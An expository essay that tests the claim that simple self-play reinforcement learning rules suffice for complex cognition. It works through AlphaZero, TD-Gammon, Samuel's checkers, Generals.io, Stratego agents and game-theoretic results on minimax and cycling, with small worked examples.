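# Do simple learning rules suffice for complex cognition? The evidence from self-play reinforcement learning

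## The claim and the terms needed to test it

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program from the London company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Its designers gave it the rules but no human games to study, no opening theory and no advice about what a good position looks like. The paper reported that AlphaZero reached superhuman strength within 24 hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program built with hand-tuned expert knowledge, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

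In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score for how things turned out. In self-play, the program's opponents are current or past copies of itself. The learning rule, the procedure that changes the program's stored numbers after each piece of experience, fits on a page. Some researchers infer from self-play results that simple learning principles can produce sophisticated thought in general. Others reply that much besides the rule contributed to the results and that the skill is narrow, but the two sides are often arguing about different claims.

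### Three claims that are easy to run together

The most modest claim, the single-game claim, is that a short learning rule plus self-play can master a given game. Match results are the obvious evidence for it, and AlphaZero's are very good. But the designers may have supplied much more than the rule, in which case the rule alone does not explain the results. Beating the strongest available opponent is also easier than holding up against every opponent, including one that looks for a particular weakness.

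The many-tasks claim holds that the same method masters dissimilar tasks without being redesigned. Silver and colleagues ran AlphaZero with almost identical settings on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and it defeated a leading program in each. They trained a separate copy from scratch for each game, so only the method carried over. The games are also rather alike, since each has two players, no hidden information, exact rules and a clear result. A proper test needs tasks that lack some of those features, and it must count every failure and every adjustment that a success required. In the late 2010s, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observed in *Rewards for Robots* that reinforcement learning had so far done best in domains that a computer can simulate perfectly.

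The cognition claim is that rules of this kind suffice for thought in general, perhaps including human thought. David Silver, one of AlphaZero's designers, later joined others in defending a similar view, that reward is enough to produce intelligence. Match results don't bear directly on the cognition claim, and even conclusive proof of the single-game claim for chess would leave it about as uncertain as before. Testing it requires evidence that such a rule produces abilities beyond winning, in settings far messier than a board game, and that the designers had not built those abilities in. Even if a simple rule can produce reasoning, people may have acquired theirs in another way. Only evidence about how people and animals learn, how much experience they need and what they are born with can settle that question.

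### The vocabulary, in a game with seven counters

The field's terms are easiest to follow in a game small enough to work out by hand. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The agent is whatever chooses and learns, here a program that plays the game. The state is the situation the agent faces, here the number of counters left on its turn. An action is a legal move. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. A policy is the set of probabilities with which the agent chooses each legal move in each state; an untrained agent might take one counter or two with equal probability in every state. The value of a state is the agent's estimate of the final outcome from there, between −1 and +1.

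The counter game is a two-player zero-sum game, since one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. It has perfect information, because both players can see everything that matters. Two-player poker is zero-sum too, but neither player can see the other's cards.

In self-play, the agent plays both sides. Even random games contain some information about which moves are better. With four counters left, a player who takes one and then continues at random, against a random opponent, wins three times in four. Taking two wins only half the time, so an agent that keeps track of results will begin to prefer taking one. Its opponent is a copy of itself, so the opponent improves as well. Once both sides have learned to take the last two counters whenever two remain, a player who faces three counters always loses. From four counters, taking one now always wins and taking two always loses, so the opponent's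 improvement has made the difference between the moves much clearer than it was in random play. The same process extends to larger piles until the agent has learned the whole solution, which is to leave the other player with three counters or six.

Tree search can also find the same move, and it requires no learning, provided the agent has the rules. The agent simulates sequences of moves before it chooses one. With four counters left, it can work out that taking one leaves three, that the opponent must then leave one or two, and that it can take whatever remains. In chess the sequences are too long to follow to the end, so the search stops early and relies on estimated values for the positions it has reached.

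For seven counters, a table with seven rows can hold all the values. Chess has far too many positions for a table, and *Rewards for Robots* describes the usual remedy, which is to use a neural network instead. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers that takes in a position and outputs a value or a policy. The same numbers are used for every position, so a correction after one game also shifts the estimates for positions the agent has never met. These shifted estimates can be good or badly wrong.

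The corrections are gradient updates. Suppose the agent's value for three counters is 0.2 and it then loses, which scores −1. The squared error is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The gradient is the rate at which this error changes as the estimate changes, here 2 × (0.2 + 1) = 2.4. The update moves the estimate a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is 0.2 − 0.1 × 2.4 = −0.04, which is closer to −1. In a network, the same calculation finds a gradient for every adjustable number and changes each one slightly to reduce the error.

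Everything the designers supply besides the learning rule counts as built-in structure, including the rules of the game, the shape of the network and the search.

### What "simple" and "complex cognition" can mean

A method can be simple in the sense that it takes few lines to write down. AlphaZero's learning rule is simple in this sense, since its core is a single equation. But a short description can leave out much of the work behind a method. In the 2020 preface to *Learning to Play*, the computer scientist Aske Plaat recalls that the game programs he worked on as a student all shared one elegant design, a search function plus an evaluation function, and he wonders, "Could intelligence be so simple?" Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had that design, but its evaluation function relied on features that grandmasters had crafted by hand.

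A method can also be called simple if it assumes little about its domain. AlphaZero had far less chess knowledge built in than Deep Blue, though it was given the complete rules and a network laid out to match the board's grid.

A learning rule can also be simple in the sense that it needs little computation and experience. AlphaZero needed a lot of both. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games alone, and the chess player trained on 44 million of them. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. Inferring that a rule needs little computation or experience because it is short therefore confuses two senses of "simple".

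"Complex cognition" is at least as ambiguous, and the counter game illustrates four things it can mean. An agent with the right seven-row table plays perfectly, so it has strong performance. An agent that simulates its opponent's replies before moving is planning. An agent that has learned that multiples of three are bad to face has an abstract concept, which no single row of the table contains. Flexible use means coping without further training when the game changes, for example when it starts with a hundred counters or players may take up to three at a time. The table has no row for a hundred, and under the changed rule the numbers to leave are multiples of four.

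Performance, planning and the use of concepts need different tests. Wins and losses measure performance. To find planning, researchers have to check whether the agent's choice depends on the consequences it has simulated. Concepts are harder to detect. With seven counters, an agent that has the idea of "multiple of three" makes exactly the same moves as one that has memorised a table, so researchers have to examine the agents' internal workings to tell them apart. Performance is by far the easiest of the three to measure, which is probably why researchers so often use it as a proxy for the others.

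### From Thorndike's monkey to Samuel's checkers

The claim that simple learning rules suffice for complex cognition is older than the computer. In the early twentieth century, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike put a box in a monkey's cage. The box held a piece of banana, and a nail and wire kept its door shut. The monkey pulled at the wire, tipped the box about, played with the nail and got in after 36 minutes. Its second attempt took 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and with repetition it stopped making the useless movements.

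Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) generalised such findings into the law of effect. When satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur in it. Discomfort weakens the connection. Under a companion law, the law of exercise, repetition also strengthens connections. Modern reinforcement learning uses much the same idea as the law of effect, with "state" for situation, "action" for response and "reward" for satisfaction.

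Thorndike then argued that these two laws "account for all learning", including imitation and reasoning. In his account of abstraction, a child learns to say "triangle" in response to white, red, large and steel triangles. The response becomes strongly associated with what the triangles share and only weakly with their colour, size and material, so the child needs no separate faculty for abstract ideas. On this view, human reason is what animal learning becomes when the associations are numerous and fine enough. Thorndike presented this last claim as a hypothesis that the facts might eventually support.

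Thorndike also saw two limits that still matter. An animal's inherited nature determines what it tries first and much of what satisfies it, so learning under his laws never starts from nothing. The other limit is delay. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns the button. The cat would learn to open the first quickly and would almost certainly never learn to open the last. A chess program rewarded only at the end of the game faces much the same problem as the cat in the slowest box.

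Value estimates get around this. *Rewards for Robots* describes a simulated robot dog that earns a reward only by kicking a ball. Its first lucky success teaches it to kick when it is standing at the ball. In a later attempt, the step that brings it to the ball also gains value, because the dog has learned that reward follows from there. Credit moves backwards in this way, one step at a time. Within about 300 attempts, the dog could do the task from any starting distance up to 25 steps.

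Arthur Samuel of IBM implemented a related idea in the 1950s. His checkers program, described in Samuel (1959), *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of terms, such as mobility or control of the centre. It carried these scores back to the current position on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. A score based on looking ahead is more reliable than an immediate score of the same position, so the program could use the first to correct the second. When a position turned out better than the program had scored it a move earlier, the program increased the weights of the terms that had raised its score.

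The program also learned by self-play. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights after each of its moves, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to move it out of a local optimum.

In the first test series of 28 games, Samuel's program went from extremely poor play to what people described as "a better-than-average player". According to his abstract, a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who programmed it. But learning was erratic. Alpha lost five of the last seven games in that series, its openings stayed weak, and it had still not learned to win one standard ending with two kings against one. Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*,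 Samuel described a much stronger program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

That record supports a modest version of the single-game claim. Samuel went further and wrote that the principles were "of course" applicable to many other situations. But he also held that a suitable problem should have a definite goal and definite, known rules, and he admitted that many economically important problems have no such rules.

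The bigger difficulty is that much of the checkers knowledge came from Samuel himself. He supplied 38 terms, of which the program used 16 at a time. His attempts to score positions without the usual checkers concepts had failed, and he could not find a satisfactory way for the program to invent its own terms. He also fixed by hand the assumption that having more pieces is good. He noted that with the sign of that term reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and learn to get better at giving pieces away.

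Samuel knew of an alternative, a randomly connected network trained by reward and punishment, and he thought it should lead to general-purpose learning machines. He set it aside because the networks people could build in 1959 were tiny compared with those of animals. AlphaZero used the network approach. Its input was the placement of the pieces and a few facts the rules require, such as whether castling is still legal. It was given no list of terms for evaluating a position, so any other features it used had to come from gradient updates.

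## How the learning rule works

In the counter game, the agent corrected its value for three counters only after it had lost. This works poorly in long games, because the agent has to correct its estimates for dozens of positions from one result, and a loss counts against the loser's good moves as much as against the blunder that caused it. Temporal-difference learning corrects an estimate after every move, using the agent's next estimate in place of the result, much as Samuel's checkers program corrected a score with one from further ahead.

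### Learning from the next estimate

The best-known early example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gave its update after move t as:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here w stands for the network's adjustable numbers, or weights, and Y(t) is its estimate of the outcome from the position at time t. The square bracket is the prediction error, the amount by which the estimate changed over one move. The learning rate α is a small constant that scales each change to the weights. The gradient ∇Y(k) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k. λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the error is used to correct earlier estimates. At λ = 0 the update corrects only the latest estimate, while at λ = 1 it also applies the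 full error to every earlier estimate in the game.

For simplicity, suppose each position has its own entry in a table, so that every gradient is 1, and the estimates for three successive positions are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.75. The move from the second position to the third raised the estimate by 0.20. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7, the update raises the second entry by 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 and the first by 0.7 times as much, or 0.014. After the last move of the game, the actual result z replaces the next estimate. Because the rules of backgammon determine z, this final correction bases the estimates on real outcomes. Without it, they could agree perfectly with one another and all be wrong.

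TD-Gammon chose moves for both sides by scoring every legal move and playing the best one. Its weights were random at first, so it played very badly. Its early games often lasted several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between competent people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed pieces and play safe, and it learned subtler ideas after several tens of thousands of games.

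Tesauro first gave the network only the number of pieces at each location. The best version trained on 200,000 games and played about as well as his earlier program, Neurogammon. That program had learned from expert games using hand-crafted features and had won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Training had also formed patterns in the new network's weights that roughly matched the features an engineer would have chosen as useful. Samuel had been unable to automate the step of finding such features.

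For the versions that challenged the best humans, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-crafted features to the input, and from version 2.0 the program also looked two moves ahead. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, and version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38. Version 2.1 then lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, though Robertie judged that the program played extremely close to the level of the world's best players and that a few of its novel strategies improved on human practice. The learning rule reached a strong intermediate level with only the raw board as input, but near-parity with champions also required expert features and a little search.

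### One training cycle of AlphaZero

Unlike TD-Gammon, which learned only values, AlphaZero also learns a policy, using training examples from tree search. Its network takes a position s and returns (p, v) = f(s), where p is the policy, a list of move probabilities for that position, and v is the position's value.

Before each move in a training game, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network computes p and v for that position, but if the game is over there, the search uses the actual result instead. The search then adds 1 to the visit count of every move along the path and includes the new value in that move's running average, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

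At each step of the path, the search picks the move a with the highest score:

Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far after move a, P(a) is the probability the network gave that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. C is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that have a high probability but that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

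Suppose a position has two legal moves, for which the network gives p = (0.8, 0.2). If both moves turn out equally good, only the bonus separates them, and 100 simulations split at about 80 to 20, matching the network's probabilities. If the visits instead split 30 to 70, then with C = 1 the bonus is 0.8 × 10 / 31 ≈ 0.26 for the first move and 0.2 × 10 / 71 ≈ 0.03 for the second. For the two total scores to be level, the second move's average value must be about 0.23 higher. A split of 30 to 70 therefore means that the search has found enough evidence for the second move to outweigh the network's strong bias towards the first.

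Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, giving π = (0.3, 0.7) in this example. During training, AlphaZero draws its move from π so that it doesn't play the same game every time. It also adds random noise to p at the start of each search so that the search occasionally examines moves to which the network gave low probabilities. The other side, run by the same network, then chooses its move in the same way. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, from the point of view of whoever was to move. Every position in the game now has two targets, the π from its search and the final z.

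Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error from the counter game. The second compares the policy with the search. For each move, it multiplies the search's probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, then adds up the products and reverses the sign. In the example, the second term starts at −(0.3 × ln 0.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.2), which is about 1.19. If training brings p to (0.3, 0.7), the term falls to its minimum of about 0.61, which is above zero because the target is spread over two moves. The third term is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from fitting chance features of particular games.

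A single update moves p only a small part of the way toward π. The network computes p from a raw score for each move, and the gradient of the middle term with respect to those scores is p − π, here (0.5, −0.5). With a step size of 0.1, the first score drops by 0.05 and the second rises by 0.05, which lowers the first move's probability from 0.80 to about 0.78. In a real network, the same update also shifts the policy in other positions, just as it shifts their values.

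Unlike TD-Gammon, AlphaZero trains its value estimate directly on the final result. This is in effect Tesauro's formula with λ = 1, where the errors between successive estimates add up to the difference between the result and the original estimate. AlphaZero still uses later judgements to correct earlier ones through its policy target, π, which depends on the values of positions several moves ahead.

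### Why the search can train the network

The cycle improves the network only because π is usually better than p. The network produces p in a single pass, while π is also based on hundreds of positions that could follow. Some of those positions may be finished games, whose results are exact. The rest have estimated values, but a position is often easier to judge after an exchange of pieces than before it.

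A neural network occasionally makes large errors, and Silver and colleagues argued that these tend to cancel out when the search averages its evaluations of many positions. The alpha-beta search in traditional chess programs assumes best play by both sides and passes a single value back up the tree, so one badly overrated position can decide the move.

The counter game shows how the gains build on each other. An untrained network rates both moves equally and gives every pile a value of 0. With four counters left, the search reaches the end of the game in a few moves, finds that taking one wins, and gives that move most of the visits. Training then adjusts the network to favour taking one from four and to rate four as a good number to face. A later search from six counters can stop when it reaches four, because the network's value for four already shows that leaving four is a mistake. Information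 about the result has moved back towards the start of the game, so the same amount of search now covers more of the game.

In chess the search can't get from the opening to checkmate, so learning depends heavily on this backward movement. A better v makes the values at the ends of the simulations more reliable, and a better p steers the simulations towards moves worth examining. The improved search produces better training targets, which improve the network again. No outside expert takes part in this loop, but DeepMind's engineers wrote the search procedure, which matters for any claim about what the learning rule did alone.

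Improvement is not guaranteed in any particular position. If v is badly wrong about a whole class of positions, the search can choose a losing move, and training will copy the mistake until a later result contradicts it. Whether the loop ends in unbeatable play depends on the game and the opponent. But the loop explains how a program can improve at a game without ever playing against a stronger player.

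### From AlphaGo Zero to MuZero

DeepMind first used this loop in AlphaGo Zero. An earlier program, AlphaGo, had trained initially on human games and beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind (2017) said it wanted the new program to reach superhuman performance with no human input, because expert knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero started from random play and went on to beat the published, champion-defeating version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

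AlphaZero then dropped two features of AlphaGo Zero. Because a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples. It had also tested each new network against the best one so far and adopted the new one only if it won more than 55% of their games. AlphaZero makes no use of symmetry and continually updates a single network.

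The early chess match described above fixed the time at one minute per move. The published version of the work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), repeated the tests with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws | About 9 hours |
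| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games | About 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, equal number of training steps | Won 61% of games | About 13 days |

AlphaZero also won matches against a newer Stockfish and against a version with a strong book of prepared openings, so the result did not depend on one weak set-up. Repeated training runs reached similar strength. The Go result is harder to interpret because AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 700,000 steps, while AlphaGo Zero's full 40-day training run lasted 3.1 million. Still, the match shows that the general method could work without the symmetry trick.

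The training times are so short mainly because of the hardware. The chess games were generated on 5,000 processors over nine hours, which is 45,000 processor-hours, or about five years on a single processor.

The best evidence of the quality of the network's judgement is how little AlphaZero had to search. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. With a tenth of its opponent's thinking time it still won the chess match, and with a hundredth it won 46% of its shogi games against Elmo. During training, the network had learned much of what older programs had to work out again at every move. AlphaZero still had to search to play at these levels, so the matches measure the network and search together and don't show how much of the skill was in the network alone.

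AlphaZero's search also needs the exact rules to compute the position that follows each imagined move. Its successor, MuZero, learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network converts the current position into an internal list of numbers. A second part takes that list and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next list. The program gets p and v from this new list. The search then proceeds much as before, but through predicted lists instead of real positions.

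IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind's New AI Masters Games Without Even Being Taught the Rules* explains that MuZero models only the aspects of its surroundings that matter for its decisions. Its lists do not have to reproduce the board. DeepMind compared this to the weather, where knowing that an umbrella keeps you dry is more useful than modeling the pattern of raindrops. The change let MuZero take on tasks for which its designers had no rules to supply, such as Atari video games. MuZero still did quite well in Ms. Pac-Man with six or seven simulations per move, too few to try every available action.

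The article's title is slightly overstated. MuZero still got the legal moves in the current position and the final result from the real game, which also enforced the rules. It had to learn to predict the consequences of moves it had not yet made. MuZero needs less information from its designers than AlphaZero does, but it has to train a model as well as a policy and a value.

### Self-play without a search

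Policy-gradient methods use neither search nor a model. The agent plays games by sampling moves from its policy, then raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. The difference between a move's result and the expected result is called the move's advantage.

In the counter game with four counters left and random play on both sides, taking one has a value of 0.5 and taking two has a value of 0, so the position is worth 0.25. Taking one has an advantage of +0.25 and taking two has an advantage of −0.25. A single game gives a very poor estimate of these numbers, because every move in a lost game scores −1, even the good ones, but the noise averages out over thousands of games. AlphaZero's search compares many moves before playing one, whereas a policy-gradient agent gets feedback only on the moves it played and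 makes up for this by playing more games.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested self-play reinforcement learning in an online war game. Two players move armies around a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, one move every half second, and win by capturing the opponent's base. Each player sees only the squares next to their own territory. The agent started from random weights and played only against its current self, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It did not learn from human games and received no reward for intermediate achievements such as capturing territory.

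The agent learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method from 2017. PPO computes the ratio between a move's new probability and its old one, and stops rewarding changes once the ratio leaves a narrow band, which Straka and colleagues set at 20% either way. If a good move had a probability of 0.20, raising it above 0.24 brings no further gain until the agent has played more games. They also added a bonus for spreading probability over several moves, so that the policy would not settle too early on one narrow strategy.

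After seven days of training on four graphics processors (GPUs), the agent played on the game's public ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Against the two highest-rated humans it won 189–67 and 32–18. The first score leaves no real doubt that the agent was the stronger player, but the second is weaker evidence, since an equal player would do that well about 3% of the time. The game requires a move every half second, which may favour a program that plays steadily under time pressure, so some of the margin could come from speed and steadiness rather than strategy.

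Straka and colleagues added three techniques to "plain" self-play. At full distance, a random agent almost never finds the enemy base, so it has almost no successes to learn from. They therefore started with the two bases only 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the gap in five stages, moving on when the agent could beat a random player in 60% of games. For the deployed version, they averaged the weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Once training was well under way, the averaged weights were stronger than the latest ones by an average of 65 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess, which means an expected score of about 59%. They also trained on only the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, which halved the time each round took.

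Even so, the list is short by the standards of the field. The previous best learning program for the game had copied expert games, received extra rewards along the way and trained against a small population of rivals. Extra rewards also sped up early learning in the newer experiments, where agents that received them led those that didn't by 150 Elo points after 24 hours but by only 90 after 48.

The training method became simpler but did not need less experience. Each round of training on four GPUs used about a million game turns, a typical game lasted about 730 turns, and training ran for tens of thousands of rounds. The total was tens of millions of games, as in AlphaZero's chess training. This much play was practical because the agent's designers had written a simulator that runs up to 40 million turns per second on one GPU.

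### Simple methods in games with hidden information

Few researchers expected such a simple method to work in games where players can't see everything. In these games, a learner training by self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, the field had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose policy gradients in such games.

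Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They measured exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could win against a fixed player than against a perfect one. This avoids a problem with ranking players by their matches, which is that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Exploitability is hard to compute exactly in large games, so they wrote code to compute it for five games that were small enough, including a version of Liar's Dice and a form of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's marks.

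They then trained agents 7,000 times, using 350 combinations of settings and over 345,000 hours of processor time. Four specialised algorithms failed to outperform three generic policy-gradient methods, including PPO. The specialised algorithms had better theoretical guarantees, but some of them have to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem at every step, and others give a network very noisy feedback.

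Rudolph and colleagues offered an explanation for the earlier poor reputation of the generic methods, which is that people had tuned them badly. The successful ones have three things in common, most visibly in an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. Its next policy is the one that maximises:

expected value − a × (distance from a reference policy) − b × (distance from the current policy)

The first term pushes the agent towards winning moves. The second keeps it unpredictable, provided the reference policy treats all moves alike, and the third limits the size of each change. PPO with an entropy bonus has close equivalents of all three. Games with hidden information seem to need a stronger second term than is usual for single-player tasks, so a researcher who used the customary settings would have seen the method fail. The generic rule is therefore simple to write down but sensitive to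 its settings, and finding good ones took a great deal of computing.

Stratego provided a much larger test. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, with more than 10³³ possible configurations, and learns an enemy piece's identity only when that piece fights. DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on the largest online Stratego platform without tree search. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reported a further advance. Its program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial efforts had cost millions.

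The conditions favoured Niemeijer. The 20 games took place over three weeks, he had time to prepare between them, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. He also earned $100 for each win on top of his fee. He had a good chance of finding any obvious weakness in Ataraxos, although 20 games against one expert are a much weaker test than the best possible opponent would provide.

Ataraxos learned by the same kind of policy gradient. Sokota and colleagues began with large updates and a strong pull towards unpredictable play, then reduced both together, which made the program less likely to cycle through strategies. But they also kept a search, which uses a second network, trained on the self-play games, to predict the identities of the hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples several of these predictions, plays out the candidate moves under each one, and uses the results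 to make one more learning update that applies only to the current decision. The same techniques produced the strongest programs yet for the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, which gives the many-tasks claim some support, at least among games that a computer can simulate quickly.

Several researchers worked on both the Stratego program and the comparison of algorithms, and Sokota had earlier helped to develop magnetic mirror descent. The Generals.io agent matters partly because a separate group in Prague built it and reached a similar conclusion in a different kind of game. Researchers still use specialised methods, though. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) presented the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, and the advances they reported were in the search.

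## What an equal opponent adds, and in which games

A program can learn from the result of a game only if better or worse play could have changed it. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses whatever they try, and a grandmaster who plays only beginners always wins, so neither can tell from the results which of their moves were better. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner.

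Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, put this in terms of gradients. Under the Elo rating system, a player's probability P of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × difference))

Here α is a constant that sets the scale. The learner improves by following the slope of this curve, which is α × P × (1 − P). Between equal players, P is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25α. Against an opponent the learner beats 99% of the time, the slope is about 0.01α, so the same improvement in play changes the results about 1/25 as much. At 99.9%, it changes them about 1/250 as much.

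In self-play the slope stays near its maximum without outside adjustment, because the opponent improves along with the learner. In OpenAI's simulated games of hide-and-seek, for example, when one side found a new tactic, the other had to learn to counter it. A coach who sets exercises of the right difficulty does a similar job, but has to know what the pupil should learn next, which nobody needs to know in self-play.

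An evenly matched opponent isn't always enough for a program to learn. Two players moving at random in Generals.io are evenly matched, but they almost never finish a game, so Straka and colleagues had to begin with the two bases close together. Two copies of a program also share the same weaknesses. If neither can exploit a certain mistake, their games won't teach either one to avoid it. Self-play keeps the problems at the right difficulty, but it doesn't ensure that every important problem comes up.

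### The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games

For one class of games there is a proof that a safe way to play exists. John von Neumann published the minimax theorem in 1928. Suppose that the two players in a zero-sum game each have a finite list of strategies and may choose among them at random. Let A be the table of the first player's winnings, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the two players choose. The first player's average winnings are then pᵀAq, and the theorem is:

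max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq) = V

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee winning if the opponent knows p and picks the most damaging reply. The middle is the lowest limit the second player can put on the first player's winnings. Because the two are equal, each player has a strategy that secures V, the value of the game, against any opponent. If the game treats both players alike, V is zero, and a player with such a strategy never loses on average. The strategy has zero exploitability. A pair of these strategies forms a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

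The theorem holds whoever the opponent is, so a program can in principle prepare for human champions without playing against a human. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with a tiny game. A program that assumes a perfect opponent chooses the branch where it is guaranteed at least 3. Its human opponent then makes a mistake, and the program scores 7. In a zero-sum game, a program that wrongly assumes a perfect opponent scores at least as much as it planned for.

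The existence of a safe strategy doesn't guarantee that players will find it through play. In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a method called fictitious play, in which each player in every round picks the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In a two-player zero-sum game, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. A learner that always plays whatever beats its own last strategy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new strategy beats the previous one every time, so the learner seems to improve steadily. But after a thousand switches it is no better than when it started, and an opponent who knows its place in the cycle can beat it in every round.

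Suppose the learner instead plays the best reply to the average of all its past moves, and switches whenever two replies are equally good. It plays rock once, paper twice and scissors three times. After that it keeps cycling through rock, paper and scissors, playing each for three rounds.

| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can win per round against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
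| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.167 |
| 15 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.067 |
| 96 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 0.010 |

The shares approach one third each, which is the equilibrium. But the learner never stops cycling, so an opponent could always beat its current choice. Only the mixture of all its past choices becomes safe. To use that mixture, designers have to store the old versions and pick one at random for each game, or combine them into a single policy. Straka and colleagues suspect that averaging the network's weights helps because the average retains responses to opponents that the latest version no longer meets.

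The guarantee holds only if there are two players with exactly opposed interests, each reply is the best possible one, and the process continues without limit. Nobody can compute the best reply to a Go program, so real systems use approximate replies to a limited set of opponents. AlphaZero plays only against its latest version and doesn't average. The theorem identifies the goal of self-play in chess and Go, but it doesn't prove that AlphaZero reached it.

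### Why some games cycle more than others

AlphaZero still improved steadily, so chess and Go can't be much like rock-paper-scissors. Game theorists call a game transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every two-player zero-sum game with the same options for both sides is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a rating, and the expected margin between two players is the difference between their ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others.

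Suppose programs A, B and C have ratings of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. On ratings alone, A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2, and A beats C by 0.4. Now add a cyclic component in which A gains 0.3 against B, B gains 0.3 against C, and C gains 0.3 against A. A still beats C, but only by 0.1. If each of these gains is 0.5 instead, C beats A by 0.1 despite its lower rating. Self-play relies on the assumption that a program that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier versions. This assumption is safe only while the differences in rating are large compared with the cyclic gains.

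When the cycles are large, there may be no best player, so Balduzzi and colleagues proposed improving a whole population. Their simplest method finds the equilibrium mixture of the players trained so far and trains a new player against that mixture. In a second version, each useful player trains only against opponents it already beats or ties with. This version ignores a player's weaknesses because training rock to do better against paper, for example, would turn it into something like scissors, and the population would no longer have a rock.

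They compared these methods with self-play on two games full of cycles. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas, and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. Both population methods did much better than the final player from self-play, and the version that ignores weaknesses did best. But when the researchers kept every player from self-play instead of only the last, self-play did slightly better in Blotto than the simpler population method. Much of self-play's weakness in Blotto apparently came from discarding the earlier players.

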